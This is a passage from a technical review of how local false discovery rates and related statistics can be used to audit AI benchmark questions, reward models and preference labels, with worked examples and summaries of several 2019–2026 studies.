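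A case with one neighbour shows how much the extra information can matter. Suppose that 70% of tests are null, that the real effects follow a normal curve with standard deviation 2, and that the noise in two tests has a correlation of 0.8. The first test has z = 2.5:

| z-value of the neighbour | lfdr of the first test |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 2.5 | 0.74 |

Shared noise easily explains a test and its neighbour both being at 2.5, but if the neighbour is at 0, the shared noise was probably small, and noise is a poor explanation for the 2.5.

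In simulations with these settings, which included 1,000 tests and a correlation that weakened with distance, the ordinary lfdr found 61 of about 300 real effects. Using one neighbour on each side raised this to 124, and using two raised it to 139. All three versions kept the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of findings, at about 0.05. When the correlation between adjacent tests was 0.5, the gain was smaller, from 62 to 86. The share of false findings also varied less between datasets when the method used neighbours.

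Karmakar and colleagues prove that using more neighbours never reduces the power of the best rule, and that a fixed cutoff controls the marginal FDR under any dependence. Both results assume that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the z-values. In simulations with 4,000 tests and estimated parameters, the more cautious of two estimation methods found 218 real effects without neighbours and 319 with two on each side. (These are the preprint's figures, and the 2025 version estimates the parameters differently.)

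The gain was smaller with correlations from real data. Among about 3,500 genetic variants selected from one chromosome for a study of human height, the number of findings rose from 49 without using neighbours to 66 using two on each side, then fell to 64 using three. The true answers are unknown, but in simulations based on the fitted model, the number of correct findings rose from 52 to 65, a gain of 25%.

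Benchmark questions also have natural neighbours, such as translations of one question or problems generated from one template. However, the method assumes that whether one test is null is independent of whether its neighbour is. That assumption fails if a wrong answer key has been copied into every translation. Two translations that both have z = 2.5 would then be good evidence of a shared fault, but the calculation above would raise the lfdr from 0.30 to 0.74, and neither would be flagged. Karmakar and colleagues suggest extending the method to cases without this independence, which benchmark screening would need.

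Pairwise comparisons between models also violate the assumption that the null hypotheses are independent, because if model A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C.

### Mixing different kinds of question

Every estimate of an lfdr depends on which tests the analyst puts in the list, as Efron's brain-scan example showed. His separate-class analysis rests on a simple identity. If a list combines classes A and B, then at any z-value

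pooled lfdr = (A's share of tests there) × (lfdr in A) + (B's share of tests there) × (lfdr in B)

The pooled figure is a weighted average, so whenever the classes differ it is too high for one and too low for the other.

Suppose a benchmark has 9,000 mathematics questions, of which 2% are faulty, and 1,000 safety questions, of which 30% are faulty because their correct answers are often debatable. Sound questions have z-values that follow N(0,1), and faulty ones N(3,1). An evaluator who wants to flag every question with an lfdr of at most 0.2 would get these results:

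| | Mathematics | Safety | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| lfdr at z = 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Lowest z-value to flag | 3.26 | 2.24 | 2.96 |

At the pooled cutoff, the lfdr is 0.38 for a mathematics question and 0.03 for a safety question. The pooled screen would find about 248 of the 480 faults and raise 15 false alarms, while two separate screens would find about 304 and raise 14.

The classes may also have different null distributions. Software can check a mathematics answer by comparing numbers, but a person or another model often has to judge a safety answer, which adds noise. If the null z-values of the safety questions had a standard deviation of 1.4, the lfdr of a safety question at z = 3 would be 0.14. An evaluator who used N(0,1) and the correct share of faulty questions would calculate 0.03. A null fitted to the whole list would barely reduce this error, because nine tenths of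 the questions are mathematical.

Splitting the list has a cost, since each class leaves fewer tests for estimating its curve. It also requires the evaluator to choose the classes, and many relevant properties, such as a question's length or difficulty, have no natural boundaries. Lin and Tokdar (2026), in *Covariate-localized False Discovery Rates*, avoid the split by letting the lfdr vary smoothly with a covariate x, which is any additional fact about a test:

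lfdr(z, x) = π0(x) f0(z) / f(z, x)

Here f(z, x) is the density of z-values among tests with covariate x. The algorithm starts with a guess about the distribution of true effects at each x. It then goes through the tests one at a time and updates the guess by Bayes' rule, most strongly at values of x close to the test's own. A bandwidth parameter, which the software chooses from the data, controls how far each update spreads. The rejection rule then lists tests from the lowest lfdr upwards for as long as the average lfdr of the list stays at or below the target, so the last test listed can have an lfdr above the target.

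Their simulations had 1,000 tests, a target of 0.1 and 30 repetitions. Each cell below gives the mean share of false findings, followed by the share of real effects found:

| Simulation | Localised lfdr | Efron's two-groups method | Benjamini-Hochberg | Best rule if the model were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects change sign with x and are most common in mid-range | 0.10, 0.83 | 0.10, 0.75 | 0.06, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.84 |
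| Effects change sign with x and vary in size | 0.08, 0.70 | 0.07, 0.57 | 0.05, 0.51 | 0.10, 0.74 |
| Effects are mostly positive | 0.10, 0.92 | 0.05, 0.84 | 0.05, 0.78 | 0.10, 0.92 |
| Two covariates | 0.11, 0.73 | 0.09, 0.59 | 0.07, 0.55 | 0.10, 0.75 |
| Two covariates that determine which tests are null | 0.12, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.58 | 0.08, 0.55 | 0.10, 1.00 |

The localised method found more real effects than Efron's in every row, but its false share slightly exceeded the target in the last two. A more careful version, which splits the data in half and scores each half with a curve fitted to the other, kept the false share at 0.10 and 0.09 in those rows and still found 70% and 88% of the effects. Much of the gain comes from using the covariate at all. ZAP, an earlier covariate method, found 76%, 68% and 92% of the effects in the first three simulations, close to the localised method in the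 second and equal to it in the third. The last row is unrealistic, since an evaluator can't know for certain from any property of a benchmark question whether it is faulty.

Lin and Tokdar also tested 7,004 pairs of neurons for synchronised firing, with distance between the neurons as one covariate. They identified 1,112 synchronised pairs with their method, against 721 with an older method in which only the null share, not the distribution of effects, varies with the covariates. Most of the additional pairs were neurons close together. These findings are plausible but unconfirmed. Pairs that share a neuron are dependent, and the method's guarantees do not yet cover dependence.

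In the mathematics and safety example, an evaluator could code the subject as 0 or 1 and estimate from the data how much information the two classes should share. This would handle the different fault rates but not different nulls, because f0 in the formula does not vary with x. An evaluator who suspects that a noisy grader has widened the null for safety questions still has to fit that class separately.

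### Gaussian nulls and biological data

Most of these simulations draw null z-values from an exact normal distribution, and several give the software that distribution. So they test how well an estimator recovers π0 and f, but hardly test what happens when f0 is wrong. The liver data have realistic correlations, but Sun and Stephens confirmed that each z-value, taken alone, followed N(0,1).

The z-values of sound benchmark questions can be far from normally distributed. Suppose 29 models each have a 90% chance of answering a sound question correctly, independently of one another. The expected number of failures is 2.9, and nine failures correspond to a z-value of about 3.8. Under the normal curve, only 0.008% of sound questions would have a z-value at least that high. The exact figure is 0.16%, about 19 times as high.

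The real datasets all come from biology, and the longest list has 17,191 tests. Biologists have studied the correlations among genes and mutations for decades, but much less is known about how language models' errors are correlated. An evaluator could get more relevant evidence by taking a benchmark whose questions people have carefully verified, changing the answer key for a random 5% of them, and checking whether one in five questions with an estimated lfdr of 0.2 is sound. This test would keep the real models, their shared errors and the coarse z-values. Ambiguous questions would be harder to plant than wrong answers, so good results with altered keys might not apply to ambiguous questions.

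## Audits of benchmark questions

Auditors of real benchmarks rarely have planted faults to check against. They usually rank the questions by how odd the models' answers look, and experts then read the top-ranked ones. None of the audits of AI benchmarks described here reports an lfdr, but the experts' verdicts show how often a suspicious question turns out to be sound, which is the frequency an lfdr should predict.

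### Why sound questions are positively correlated

Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. Suppose the total contains everything that the answers reveal about a model's ability. Then it can't matter that one model got question 5 right and question 8 wrong while another with the same total did the reverse. If a model's luck on one question is also independent of its luck on the next, only one kind of curve satisfies this condition, the Rasch model:

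P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the model's ability and b_j is the question's difficulty.

Suppose half the models are weak and half are strong. Weak models have a 40% chance of passing one question and a 20% chance of passing another, while strong models have 80% and 60% chances. A randomly chosen model passes both with probability 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6), or 0.28. If results on the two questions were independent, the probability would be the product of the overall pass rates, 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The difference of 0.04 is the covariance, which is positive because strong models do better on both questions. Now suppose the second question has a wrong answer key, so that weak models pass it 60% of the time and strong models 20%. The probability of passing both falls to 0.20, and the covariance falls to −0.04.

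The argument does not require all of the Rasch model's assumptions. It holds whenever a single ability raises the chance of success on every question, whatever the shape of the curves relating ability to success. It can fail when a benchmark measures several abilities, because a skill that helps on one sound question may hurt on another.

Truong and colleagues turn this into three scores for each question. One is its average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions. A tetrachoric correlation treats each right or wrong answer as a hidden normal variable that did or did not cross a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the hidden variables. It becomes unstable when no model falls into one of the four right-or-wrong combinations. Another score is the item-total correlation, which compares the answers to one question with the models' total scores. The last is the item Z-score,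 which adds up a question's covariances with all the others:

Z_j = √(n − 1) × Σ Cov(j, k) / √(Σ Var(j) Var(k))

Both sums run over every other question k, and n is the number of models. A negative value on any of the three scores is a reason to inspect the question.

### Expert review of nine benchmarks

The audit used answers from the public HELM leaderboard. Truong and colleagues sorted each benchmark by average tetrachoric correlation, and reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each:

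| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Who checked the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90 | 997 | Psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 79 | 271 | The same psychologist |
| AIR-Bench (safety) | 41 | 5,693 | One of the benchmark's authors |
| ThaiExam | 40 | 560 | Native Thai-speaking expert |
| MedQA | 91 | 998 | Two licensed medical professionals |
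| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | The same two |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | The same two |
| OpenBookQA | 91 | 500 | Checked against public sources |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 79 | 565 | Checked against public sources |

On the benchmark with the best result, 84% of the flagged questions had substantive flaws. The reviewers found ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faulty grading. For one GSM8K question, the grading software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". An econometrics question refers to "question 21", which the models were not given. In a ThaiExam question, text-recognition software had apparently misread the Thai numeral for seven as three, which removed the correct answer from the options.

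When Truong and colleagues drew random subsets of the GSM8K models, the share of real faults among the top 50 questions rose with the number of models and varied less between draws. The share also rose as they added developers, larger models and newer models. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. AIR-Bench and ThaiExam fall short of this, with about 40 models each.

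Land and Bikel (2026) report a similar experiment with a different score in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. With 114 models, 98% of the 100 questions ranked highest by that score had wrong labels. The share fell to 97% with 57 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. These smaller panels kept the full range of ability, so the share would probably be lower still with seven models from one developer.

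Reviewers spend most of their time on grading faults, because they have to read the models' answers as well as the question, so Truong and colleagues tried a language model as a first reviewer. They gave OpenAI's o1 the question, the key and several models' answers, and asked it to judge whether the question was valid, name the type of fault and justify its verdict. They report 98% precision on the first 100 GSM8K questions, which normally means that 98% of the questions o1 called invalid were invalid. But only about 30 of the 100 were invalid, and a single false alarm among 31 flags would lower precision to 97%. The figure may therefore be the share of all 100 verdicts that were correct. The test also covered only one benchmark, where most faults were easy to recognise once someone had read the answers.

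### An average lfdr from the experts' verdicts

Of the 50 flagged questions, 42 (84%) were faulty and eight were sound. The sound questions are the null cases, so the list's average local false discovery rate (lfdr) is 8/50, or 0.16.

The figure of 0.16 comes from the reviewers, who judged eight of the 50 questions to be sound. The correlations only determined which questions they read and did not predict this result. The figure is also optimistic because it comes from the best of nine benchmarks. Even for that benchmark, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.07 to 0.29, because the reviewers read only 50 questions.

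An average of 0.16 also says little about the fiftieth question. Land and Bikel's longer ranking shows how quickly the lfdr can rise down a list. They collected answers to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks and described each question with a four-parameter curve:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model agrees with the answer key. The audit fitted each question twice, with d fixed at 0 and at 1, and scored it by the average log-likelihood per model at d = 0 minus that at d = 1. A positive score means that the answers fit better if stronger models move away from the key. Of the 19,164 questions that could be fitted, 874 had positive scores.

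They report the share of wrong or subjective labels among the top 437 questions, among all 874, and among the rest. Simple subtraction gives the share in each part of the ranking:

| Rank | Wrong or subjective label | Average lfdr |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 437 | 93% | 0.07 |
| 438 to 874 | 69% | 0.31 |
| 875 to 19,164 | 3% | 0.97 |

This table is a crude, three-step lfdr curve, and it is the closest thing to a published one for benchmark questions. It implies that about 7% of all the questions had a wrong or subjective label and that the score identified a little over half of them.

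The verdicts came from a language model, GPT-5.4, which weighed other models' arguments for and against each key. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models in the panel, though removing it hardly changed the ranking. If strong models share a misconception, however, they will disagree with a correct key, and the judge may make the same mistake. In a manual review, Land and Bikel found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a key where "subjective" would have been more accurate.

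*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller audit with a less informative ranking. The team assembled 380 multiple-choice questions on bioengineering from 22 research groups. After testing the models, they combined the questions with the highest and lowest accuracy into a set of 40. Experts from other groups reviewed the set without knowing which questions had high or low accuracy, and flagged 21 for revision or removal. The reported results use the remaining 359 of the 380.

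The average lfdr of the reviewed set was therefore 19/40, or about 0.48. Accuracy alone is weak evidence of a fault, since a question that every model gets right may be easy. The 21 withheld questions are 5.5% of the benchmark, but this is a minimum for the fault rate because nobody re-examined the other 340. Every question had passed expert review and central quality control before the models saw it, so careful authors can miss faults that show up only in the models' answers.

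### Running an estimator on the scores

The standard normal, N(0,1), is the wrong null for a fault test using the item Z-score, even though the score's name suggests that null and the score looks ready for a package like locfdr.

A z-score near zero indicates a question unrelated to the rest of the benchmark, and sound questions should have positive scores. With N(0,1) as the null, locfdr would therefore report the sound questions as discoveries and give high lfdrs to many of the broken ones. An evaluator who deleted the questions with a low lfdr would remove most of the benchmark and keep many of the broken questions.

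N(0,1) is also much too narrow for questions that really are unrelated to the rest. The denominator of Z_j treats the other questions as independent of one another, but they all depend on ability. If the average correlation among p other questions of similar difficulty is r, the Z-score of an unrelated question has a standard deviation of about

√(1 + (p − 1) r)

With 999 other questions and r = 0.1, this is about 10. A typical sound question would have a mean Z-score of about 30 if 90 independent models answered it. The gap between a sound question and a useless one is therefore about three standard deviations, not the 30 implied by the formula. With 40 models the gap shrinks to two, and it is smaller still if some models are related.

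An empirical null avoids the wrong centre because it is fitted to the bulk of the scores, which should come from sound questions. But the expected score of a sound question depends on its difficulty. A question that half the models pass can have a correlation of up to about 0.80 with a normally distributed total. For a question that 98% pass, the maximum is about 0.35, even if the question is perfectly written. A single null for the whole benchmark would therefore make very easy and very hard questions look faulty. An evaluator would need a separate null for each level of difficulty, and most of the nine benchmarks have fewer than a thousand questions to divide among those levels.

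Binary answers cause particular trouble when all or nearly all models get the same result on a question. If 89 of 90 models pass, the question's score depends entirely on which model failed. If it was the best model, the correlation is negative, even though an occasional slip is ordinary. If all the models agree, the correlation can't be computed, so Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 questions (8% of the total) on which every generative model gave the same answer. A correlation-based lfdr would therefore leave out the few questions that all models get "wrong", which are among the most suspicious in any benchmark.

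To combine the three scores, Truong and colleagues convert each question's rank on each score into the matching point on a normal curve and average the results. The converted values could easily be mistaken for usable z-values. For a single score, they always form a standard normal histogram, whether 1% or 60% of the questions are faulty, so an lfdr package would fit an N(0,1) null and report no faults. The conversion is fine for ranking, but it removes the information needed to estimate an lfdr.

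A likelihood ratio is a more promising starting point, because Bayes' rule can turn it into a probability. If 5% of labels are wrong, the lfdr would be

lfdr = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × likelihood ratio)

Land and Bikel's score is an average over 114 models, so the logarithm of the full likelihood ratio is 114 times the score. One of the questions they flagged comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answer keys two independent experts had confirmed. Its score of 0.136 gives a likelihood ratio of about five million and an lfdr of about four in a million, but they count it as a false positive. They think weak models guess on such questions while stronger ones converge on a plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a wrong key. The formula also treats the models as independent, although they share training data and methods. Land and Bikel removed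 near-duplicates, but some remaining pairs had correlations as high as 0.78.

A better way to estimate an lfdr from any of these scores is to have experts review a few hundred questions from across the whole range of scores, then use their verdicts to fit a smooth curve for the share of sound questions at each score. This method doesn't assume a theoretical null or independence between models. However, reviewers have to read some unsuspicious questions as well as the top 50, and the curve might not apply to a benchmark with different kinds of fault.

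### Two fault rates for GSM8K

The evaluator first has to decide what counts as a fault. Truong and colleagues tested their scores on GSM8K against earlier annotations that mark 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid. That rate is higher than the figure of about 5% that they quote from the same annotators elsewhere. The earlier annotators looked only for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. The new reviewer, guided by the scores, found 16 more invalid questions.

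When Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults, they found about 30% of the first 100 questions invalid. Their percentages correspond to 28 grading faults, one ambiguous question and one wrong answer key. The grading faults came from one piece of software, not from the questions, so a team that runs GSM8K with a better grader might have almost none of them.

The two rates lead to very different screens. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, used labels from this audit and the earlier one to compare many scores. On GSM8K, the item Z-score ranked a random faulty question as more suspicious than a random sound one 87% of the time. If both groups followed normal curves of equal width, their centres would be 1.6 standard deviations apart. With this separation and 997 questions, a screen would give the following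 results:

| | 8.8% faulty | 30% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with an lfdr of at most 0.2, if the evaluator knows the null | 6 | 92 |
| Real faults among them | 5 or 6 | 82 |
| lfdr at the cutoff if the evaluator fits the null with medians | 0.47 | 0.66 |

At the lower rate, a score that ranks questions fairly well allows almost no confident verdicts. At the higher rate it would allow many, but the faulty questions distort the fitted null so badly that the evaluator would miss them. The last row uses Roquain and Verzelen's simple median-based fit and assumes the evaluator knows everything else exactly. Their n/log n limit is consistent with these results. For 997 questions it is about 144, which is above the 88 faults under one definition and below the roughly 300 under the other.

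Real scores do not follow these normal curves exactly. Truong and colleagues found many faulty questions near the top of their ranked list, but the proportion fell quickly further down, which suggests that some faulty questions have extreme scores and others score almost like sound ones. A wrong answer key can completely reverse the usual pattern, whereas an ambiguous question may only weaken it.

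Grading faults are also harder to detect when many questions share them. If the software rejects decimal places on 28% of the questions, models that write "15.0" will fail all of them, so these questions will be positively correlated with one another. If the correlation is 0.5 within the faulty group and zero with everything else, a faulty question's average correlation is 0.14. This is clearly positive, even though the question measures formatting rather than arithmetic. It is a milder case of the earlier problem, in which a fault common to most signals becomes part of the null.

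### Tests of questions that do have a null

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, use a method closer to a conventional hypothesis test. They order six models by overall performance and collect 20 answers from each model to each question. Their null hypothesis is that the chance of a correct answer never falls from one model to the next stronger one. For each question, they fit the best curve that never falls and measure how much worse it fits than the raw results. They then use simulation to estimate the largest probability, under the null, of a fit at least this poor, and flag the question if that probability is at most 0.05.

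The result behaves roughly like a p-value, but the flag rates are a reason not to pass it to an FDR procedure or an lfdr package. On GSM8K, the test flagged 3.8% of questions with six models from the Qwen2.5 family, 8.9% with six Qwen3 models and 28.1% with models from a mixture of developers. If the null were true for every question, the test should flag about 5% or fewer. The Qwen2.5 result is therefore compatible with a benchmark that has no faults, while the mixed result implies that the null is false for at least 24% of the questions. But the questions were the same each time, so their wording and answer keys can't explain the difference.

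The null is false whenever a weaker model is truly better at a particular question, which can easily happen between developers with different training data. On GPQA, the test flagged between 48% and 58% of questions, while Land and Bikel's method flagged only six of 165, or 4%, in the Diamond subset. With twenty answers per model, the test is sensitive to the peculiarities of the six models used, and with a hundred it would be more so. A low lfdr from this test would mean that the models' order is wrong for the question, not necessarily that the question is faulty. Hu and colleagues treat the flags as a reason for review, and note that they have not shown that the test controls false positives in every case the null allows.

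No published study appears to have estimated an lfdr for the questions of an AI benchmark, but researchers have used local error rates on exams for people. Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection*, looked for leaked questions and the candidates who had seen them in a professional licensing exam. They began with the Rasch model and added a bonus δ that applies only when a cheating candidate meets a leaked question:

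log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty + δ

Candidates also answer leaked questions faster, so the model includes response times. Software then draws many combinations of abilities, difficulties, cheaters and leaks, in proportion to how well each fits the data. A question's lfdr, the probability that it is null, is the share of draws in which it is not leaked.

This method works directly with right and wrong answers, so it needs no z-values or histogram. It is particularly well suited to finding benchmark questions that appeared in some models' training data, which are much like leaked exam questions. An evaluator looking for wrong answer keys could replace the bonus with a term that reverses the effect of ability. The weak point is the baseline model, because Chen and colleagues attribute every departure from it to leaks. On a benchmark that measures several abilities, many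 departures would have other causes. They suggest checking the baseline on earlier exams with no leaks, but few AI benchmarks have a version known to be free of leaks.

*Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) applies similar ideas to reused exam questions. After each exam, its procedure flags as few questions as possible while keeping the expected share of deteriorated questions among the unflagged ones below a limit. This guarantee may be more useful for a benchmark, because users care about the questions that remain. For Land and Bikel's ranking, the corresponding share was about 3%.

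A question shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) tests for this in a personality questionnaire answered by women and men, using Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%. On one scale, Benjamini-Hochberg and a competing method both selected six items, Benjamini-Hochberg alone selected five more, and the other method alone selected one more. The null here is a group difference of exactly zero, so N(0,1) is a much more natural null distribution than it is for correlations between questions. An evaluator could use this approach to compare models from two developers, or models released before and after a benchmark's publication. With 40 to 90 models in total, however, each group would be small and its models closely related.

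### Checks that read the questions

Response patterns can't reveal a fault that affects all the models and questions alike, but someone who reads the questions might notice it. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) use language models to read multiple-choice questions for faults. Their toolkit checks whether a question appears online, whether a model can guess the answer from the options alone without working out the question, and whether the question breaks any of 19 writing rules from education research. They ran it on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks.

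The flaw rates are far above those in the other audits. The toolkit found 47% of TruthfulQA online, and every question in HellaSwag broke at least two writing rules. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, more than 90% of questions appeared to break at least two. Many of these flaws are minor by the standards of Truong and colleagues, since a clumsily worded question can still have one correct answer. Even so, average accuracy was 75% on questions with at least two writing errors and 83% on the rest. Removing the flawed questions moved some of the ten models tested by up to two places in the ranking.

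These rates also have a multiple-testing problem, because each question is checked against 19 rules. Balepur and colleagues compared their judges with people's verdicts on exam questions from higher education. The published accuracy and F1 score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge of writing errors on the AI benchmarks, imply that it wrongly reported a violation about 12% of the time. At that rate, a flawless question would appear to break 2.3 rules on average. If the errors were independent, about two thirds of flawless questions would appear to break at least two. The toolkit uses the best judge for each rule, so its real error rate may be lower. Still, MMLU questions appeared to break 12% of the rules on average, which is about what false alarms alone would produce at that rate. HellaSwag questions appeared to break 42%, so most of those violations are probably real.

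## Audits of reward models and preference labels

Experts can check a benchmark's answer key, but a poem or a piece of advice has no reference score, so auditors of reward models look for inconsistency instead. If a typo in the prompt greatly reduces a reward model's confidence about which of two answers is better, the model is unreliable whatever the right score was. Reward Auditor, a framework by Zang and colleagues, tests statistically for this kind of inconsistency.

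### How Reward Auditor tests for a weakness

Each of the 1,300 tests covers one reward model, one perturbation and one subset of a benchmark called RM-Bench. Its raw data are the drops D in the model's confidence in the better answer, one for each preference pair. Each pair serves as its own comparison, so it doesn't matter that some pairs are harder than others. Two numbers summarise the drops over N pairs:

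effect size e = mean of D / standard deviation of D

t = e × √N

The effect size measures the damage, and t measures how hard it would be to explain by chance. The auditor recalculates t after each of B rounds of random sign flips. If c of the B values are at least as large as the real one, then

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value keeps the false-alarm rate from exceeding its nominal level, but it also limits how small the p-value can be. With 999 repetitions the minimum is 0.001, which corresponds to a z-value of about 3.1. Among a million true nulls, about a thousand would reach this minimum by chance, and an lfdr estimator could not distinguish them from far stronger results with the same p-value.

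The audit reports a weakness only if p is below the chosen threshold and e is above a margin m, so that a trivial drop isn't reported just because the sample is huge. There is no default margin. In one experiment, Zang and colleagues set m to the largest effect among the models whose drop was not significant.

Randomly flipping signs is appropriate only if chance alone would produce drops and rises of equal size. Confidence doesn't meet this condition because it cannot exceed 1. Suppose a model scores the better answer 4 points higher, which gives a confidence of 0.982, and a perturbation moves that lead up or down by 2 points at random. The confidence becomes 0.998 or 0.881, so it falls by 0.043 on average even though the average lead has not changed. With enough pairs, the test would flag this drop as a weakness. It would be fair to report that the model is erratic, but the result would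 not show that the perturbation pushes scores in a particular direction. Running the same test on the score lead would distinguish erratic scoring from a directional shift.

The test also detects only drops in confidence. Zang and colleagues argue that a perturbation that raises confidence poses no risk. This is doubtful for some of their perturbations, since a model that becomes more confident when answers get longer may just be rewarding length.

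### The group-aware rule

Five of the ten perturbations change the prompt: extra quotation marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. The other five change the answers: synonyms, a longer version, Markdown formatting, a translation, and a translation with added structure. Changes to the answers do more damage, so a single threshold for all ten would waste power. The group-aware rule gives each test a weight w, the estimated probability that its null is true. Given L tests and a level α, it finds the largest k for which at least k tests satisfy

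p ≤ α × k / (L × w)

and rejects those nulls. If every w is 1, this is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. A weight of 0.5 doubles a test's threshold.

One way to set the weights, which meets a condition in the paper's theorem, is to divide the share of a group's p-values above some point η by 1 − η. In a group of five tests with η at 0.5, one p-value above 0.5 gives a weight of 0.4, and two give 0.8. A single p-value crossing 0.5 can therefore halve the thresholds for the whole group.

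These weights are null probabilities but not lfdrs, because every test in a group gets the same weight regardless of its p-value. An lfdr would be w / f(p), where w is the group's weight and f is the density of its p-values. Five p-values are too few to estimate a density, but the 130 results from all 26 models on one group of perturbations might be enough for a rough estimate.

The theorem bounds the FDR for a broad class of correlated tests, but the bound is α plus error terms that shrink slowly as the list grows. For 1,300 independent tests with half the nulls rejected and α at 0.05, the bound exceeds 0.5. The true FDR may well be near 0.05, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

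### What the audit found

Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 reward models fail on the chat subset. Their table marks at least one significant drop for 22 models, and drops under both kinds of perturbation for 15, so the count depends on what qualifies as failing. Translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Effects were far rarer in mathematics and code:

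| Subset | Significant drops out of 260 tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts that a model should accept | 113 | 43% |
| Chat | 107 | 41% |
| Mathematics | 28 | 11% |
| Code | 16 | 6% |

These shares affect how to estimate an lfdr from the audit. If over 40% of tests show significant effects, the null share is probably below 60%, and an empirical null fitted to the bulk of the results would treat many real weaknesses as null effects. Pooling the subsets would also be a mistake, because a pooled lfdr would hide that a borderline drop is much more likely to be real in chat than in code.

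The significance marks can't easily be converted back to z-values. For a fixed number of pairs, a larger effect should have a smaller p-value, yet in the chat table an effect of 0.192 is unmarked for one model while an effect of 0.109 is marked for another. Correcting each model's results separately could produce this pattern.

The effect sizes allow a crude version of the symmetric-null bound. In the chat subset, 94 effects are drops of at least 0.2 standard deviations and seven are rises of at least 0.2. If chance effects are symmetric, at most about 7% of the large drops are due to chance. Between 0.20 and 0.25, just past the cutoff, there are 18 drops and four rises, so the bound on the lfdr there is about 0.22. The weakest findings therefore look about three times as likely to be due to chance as the average one, although the small counts make this ratio very uncertain. The random movements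 described above would also make the bound too low, because they produce more large drops than large rises.

The same count does not work on the safety prompts, which have 90 large drops and 44 large rises. Some of the rises exceed one standard deviation, far too much for chance, so the perturbations did make some models more confident. These real rises make the bound of 0.49 too high to be useful.

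Neither calculation accounts for the extensive dependence in the data. Thirteen of the 26 models have Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 in their names, so they probably share much of their training. In one safety subset, the rank correlation between a model's weakness to prompt changes and its weakness to answer changes was 0.90. The models also read the same prompts, so one bad perturbation can lower the confidence of all of them. In the paper's example of a lengthened answer, the original correctly says that the 23rd of a month beginning on a Monday is a Tuesday, but the longer version says it is a Wednesday. If that was the preferred answer in its pair, a good reward model should lose confidence in it. An lfdr near zero would show that the drop was not due to chance, but the fault would lie in the perturbation rather than the model.

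### Does a weak reward model train a worse policy?

Zang and colleagues also tested whether their findings matter for training. They chose five reward models with low risk on the chat subset and five with high risk, and used each to train two copies of the same language model, one on clean data and the other on perturbed prompts and answers. GPT-5 then compared the two copies' answers to 100 prompts. The copy trained on perturbed data won less often when the reward model's risk was higher (rank correlation −0.881). The change in plain accuracy under perturbation predicted the outcome much less well (correlation −0.261).

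Picking models from the two extremes inflates a correlation like this one. If all five risky models had done worse than all five safe ones, and the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average −0.76. The experiment is good evidence that models at opposite ends of the audit differ in practice, but it provides little evidence about models in the middle, where the borderline lfdrs are. The training also used the same benchmark subset as the audit.

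### The probability that a label is flipped

Preference labels are harder to audit than reward models because most pairs have only one label, which is too little data for an ordinary hypothesis test. Auditors can still estimate the probability that a label is wrong if a model predicts which response in the pair is better.

Suppose annotators record the opposite of the true preference in a share ε of pairs, at random. For one pair, a model that has not seen the label gives probability p that the recorded choice is the truly preferred answer. The record can then arise in two ways. Either the recorded choice is right and the annotator reported it faithfully, with probability (1 − ε)p, or it is wrong and the annotator flipped it, with probability ε(1 − p). Bayes' rule gives

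P(flipped) = ε(1 − p) / [ε(1 − p) + (1 − ε)p]

When p is 0.1, the model strongly disagrees with the label, but the probability of a flip is only 0.50 if ε is 0.1 and 0.69 if ε is 0.2, because flips are rare.

This is a fault test with the null "this label is right". The null share is 1 − ε, and the label's lfdr is one minus the flip probability, or 0.50 and 0.31 in the two examples. To reach an lfdr of 0.2 when ε is 0.1, p must be below 0.027, so the model must assign a probability of more than 97% to the annotator being wrong.

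The formula has the same structure as π0 f0 / f, but the likelihood of each label comes from the model, whereas an ordinary lfdr estimator estimates f from a histogram of all the tests. If the model is wrong, collecting many more labels will not necessarily reveal the error.

The flip rate ε is also hard to estimate. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, which looks for label errors, on five public datasets with a total of 921,387 samples. It flagged 1.4% of the samples in one dataset and 47.8% in another. For a label with p = 0.1, those rates, used as ε, give flip probabilities of 0.12 and 0.89. The higher rate is hard to believe as an error rate. A program that could not predict the labels at all would disagree with about half of them, so 47.8% may mainly show that the preferences in that dataset are hard to predict.

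### When the model learned from the same labels

The probability p usually comes from a reward model trained on the same labels being audited, so the argument is circular. If the model has memorised a flipped label, it might give the recorded choice a probability of 0.95. With ε at 0.1, the flip probability is then 0.006, and the screen does not flag the flipped label.

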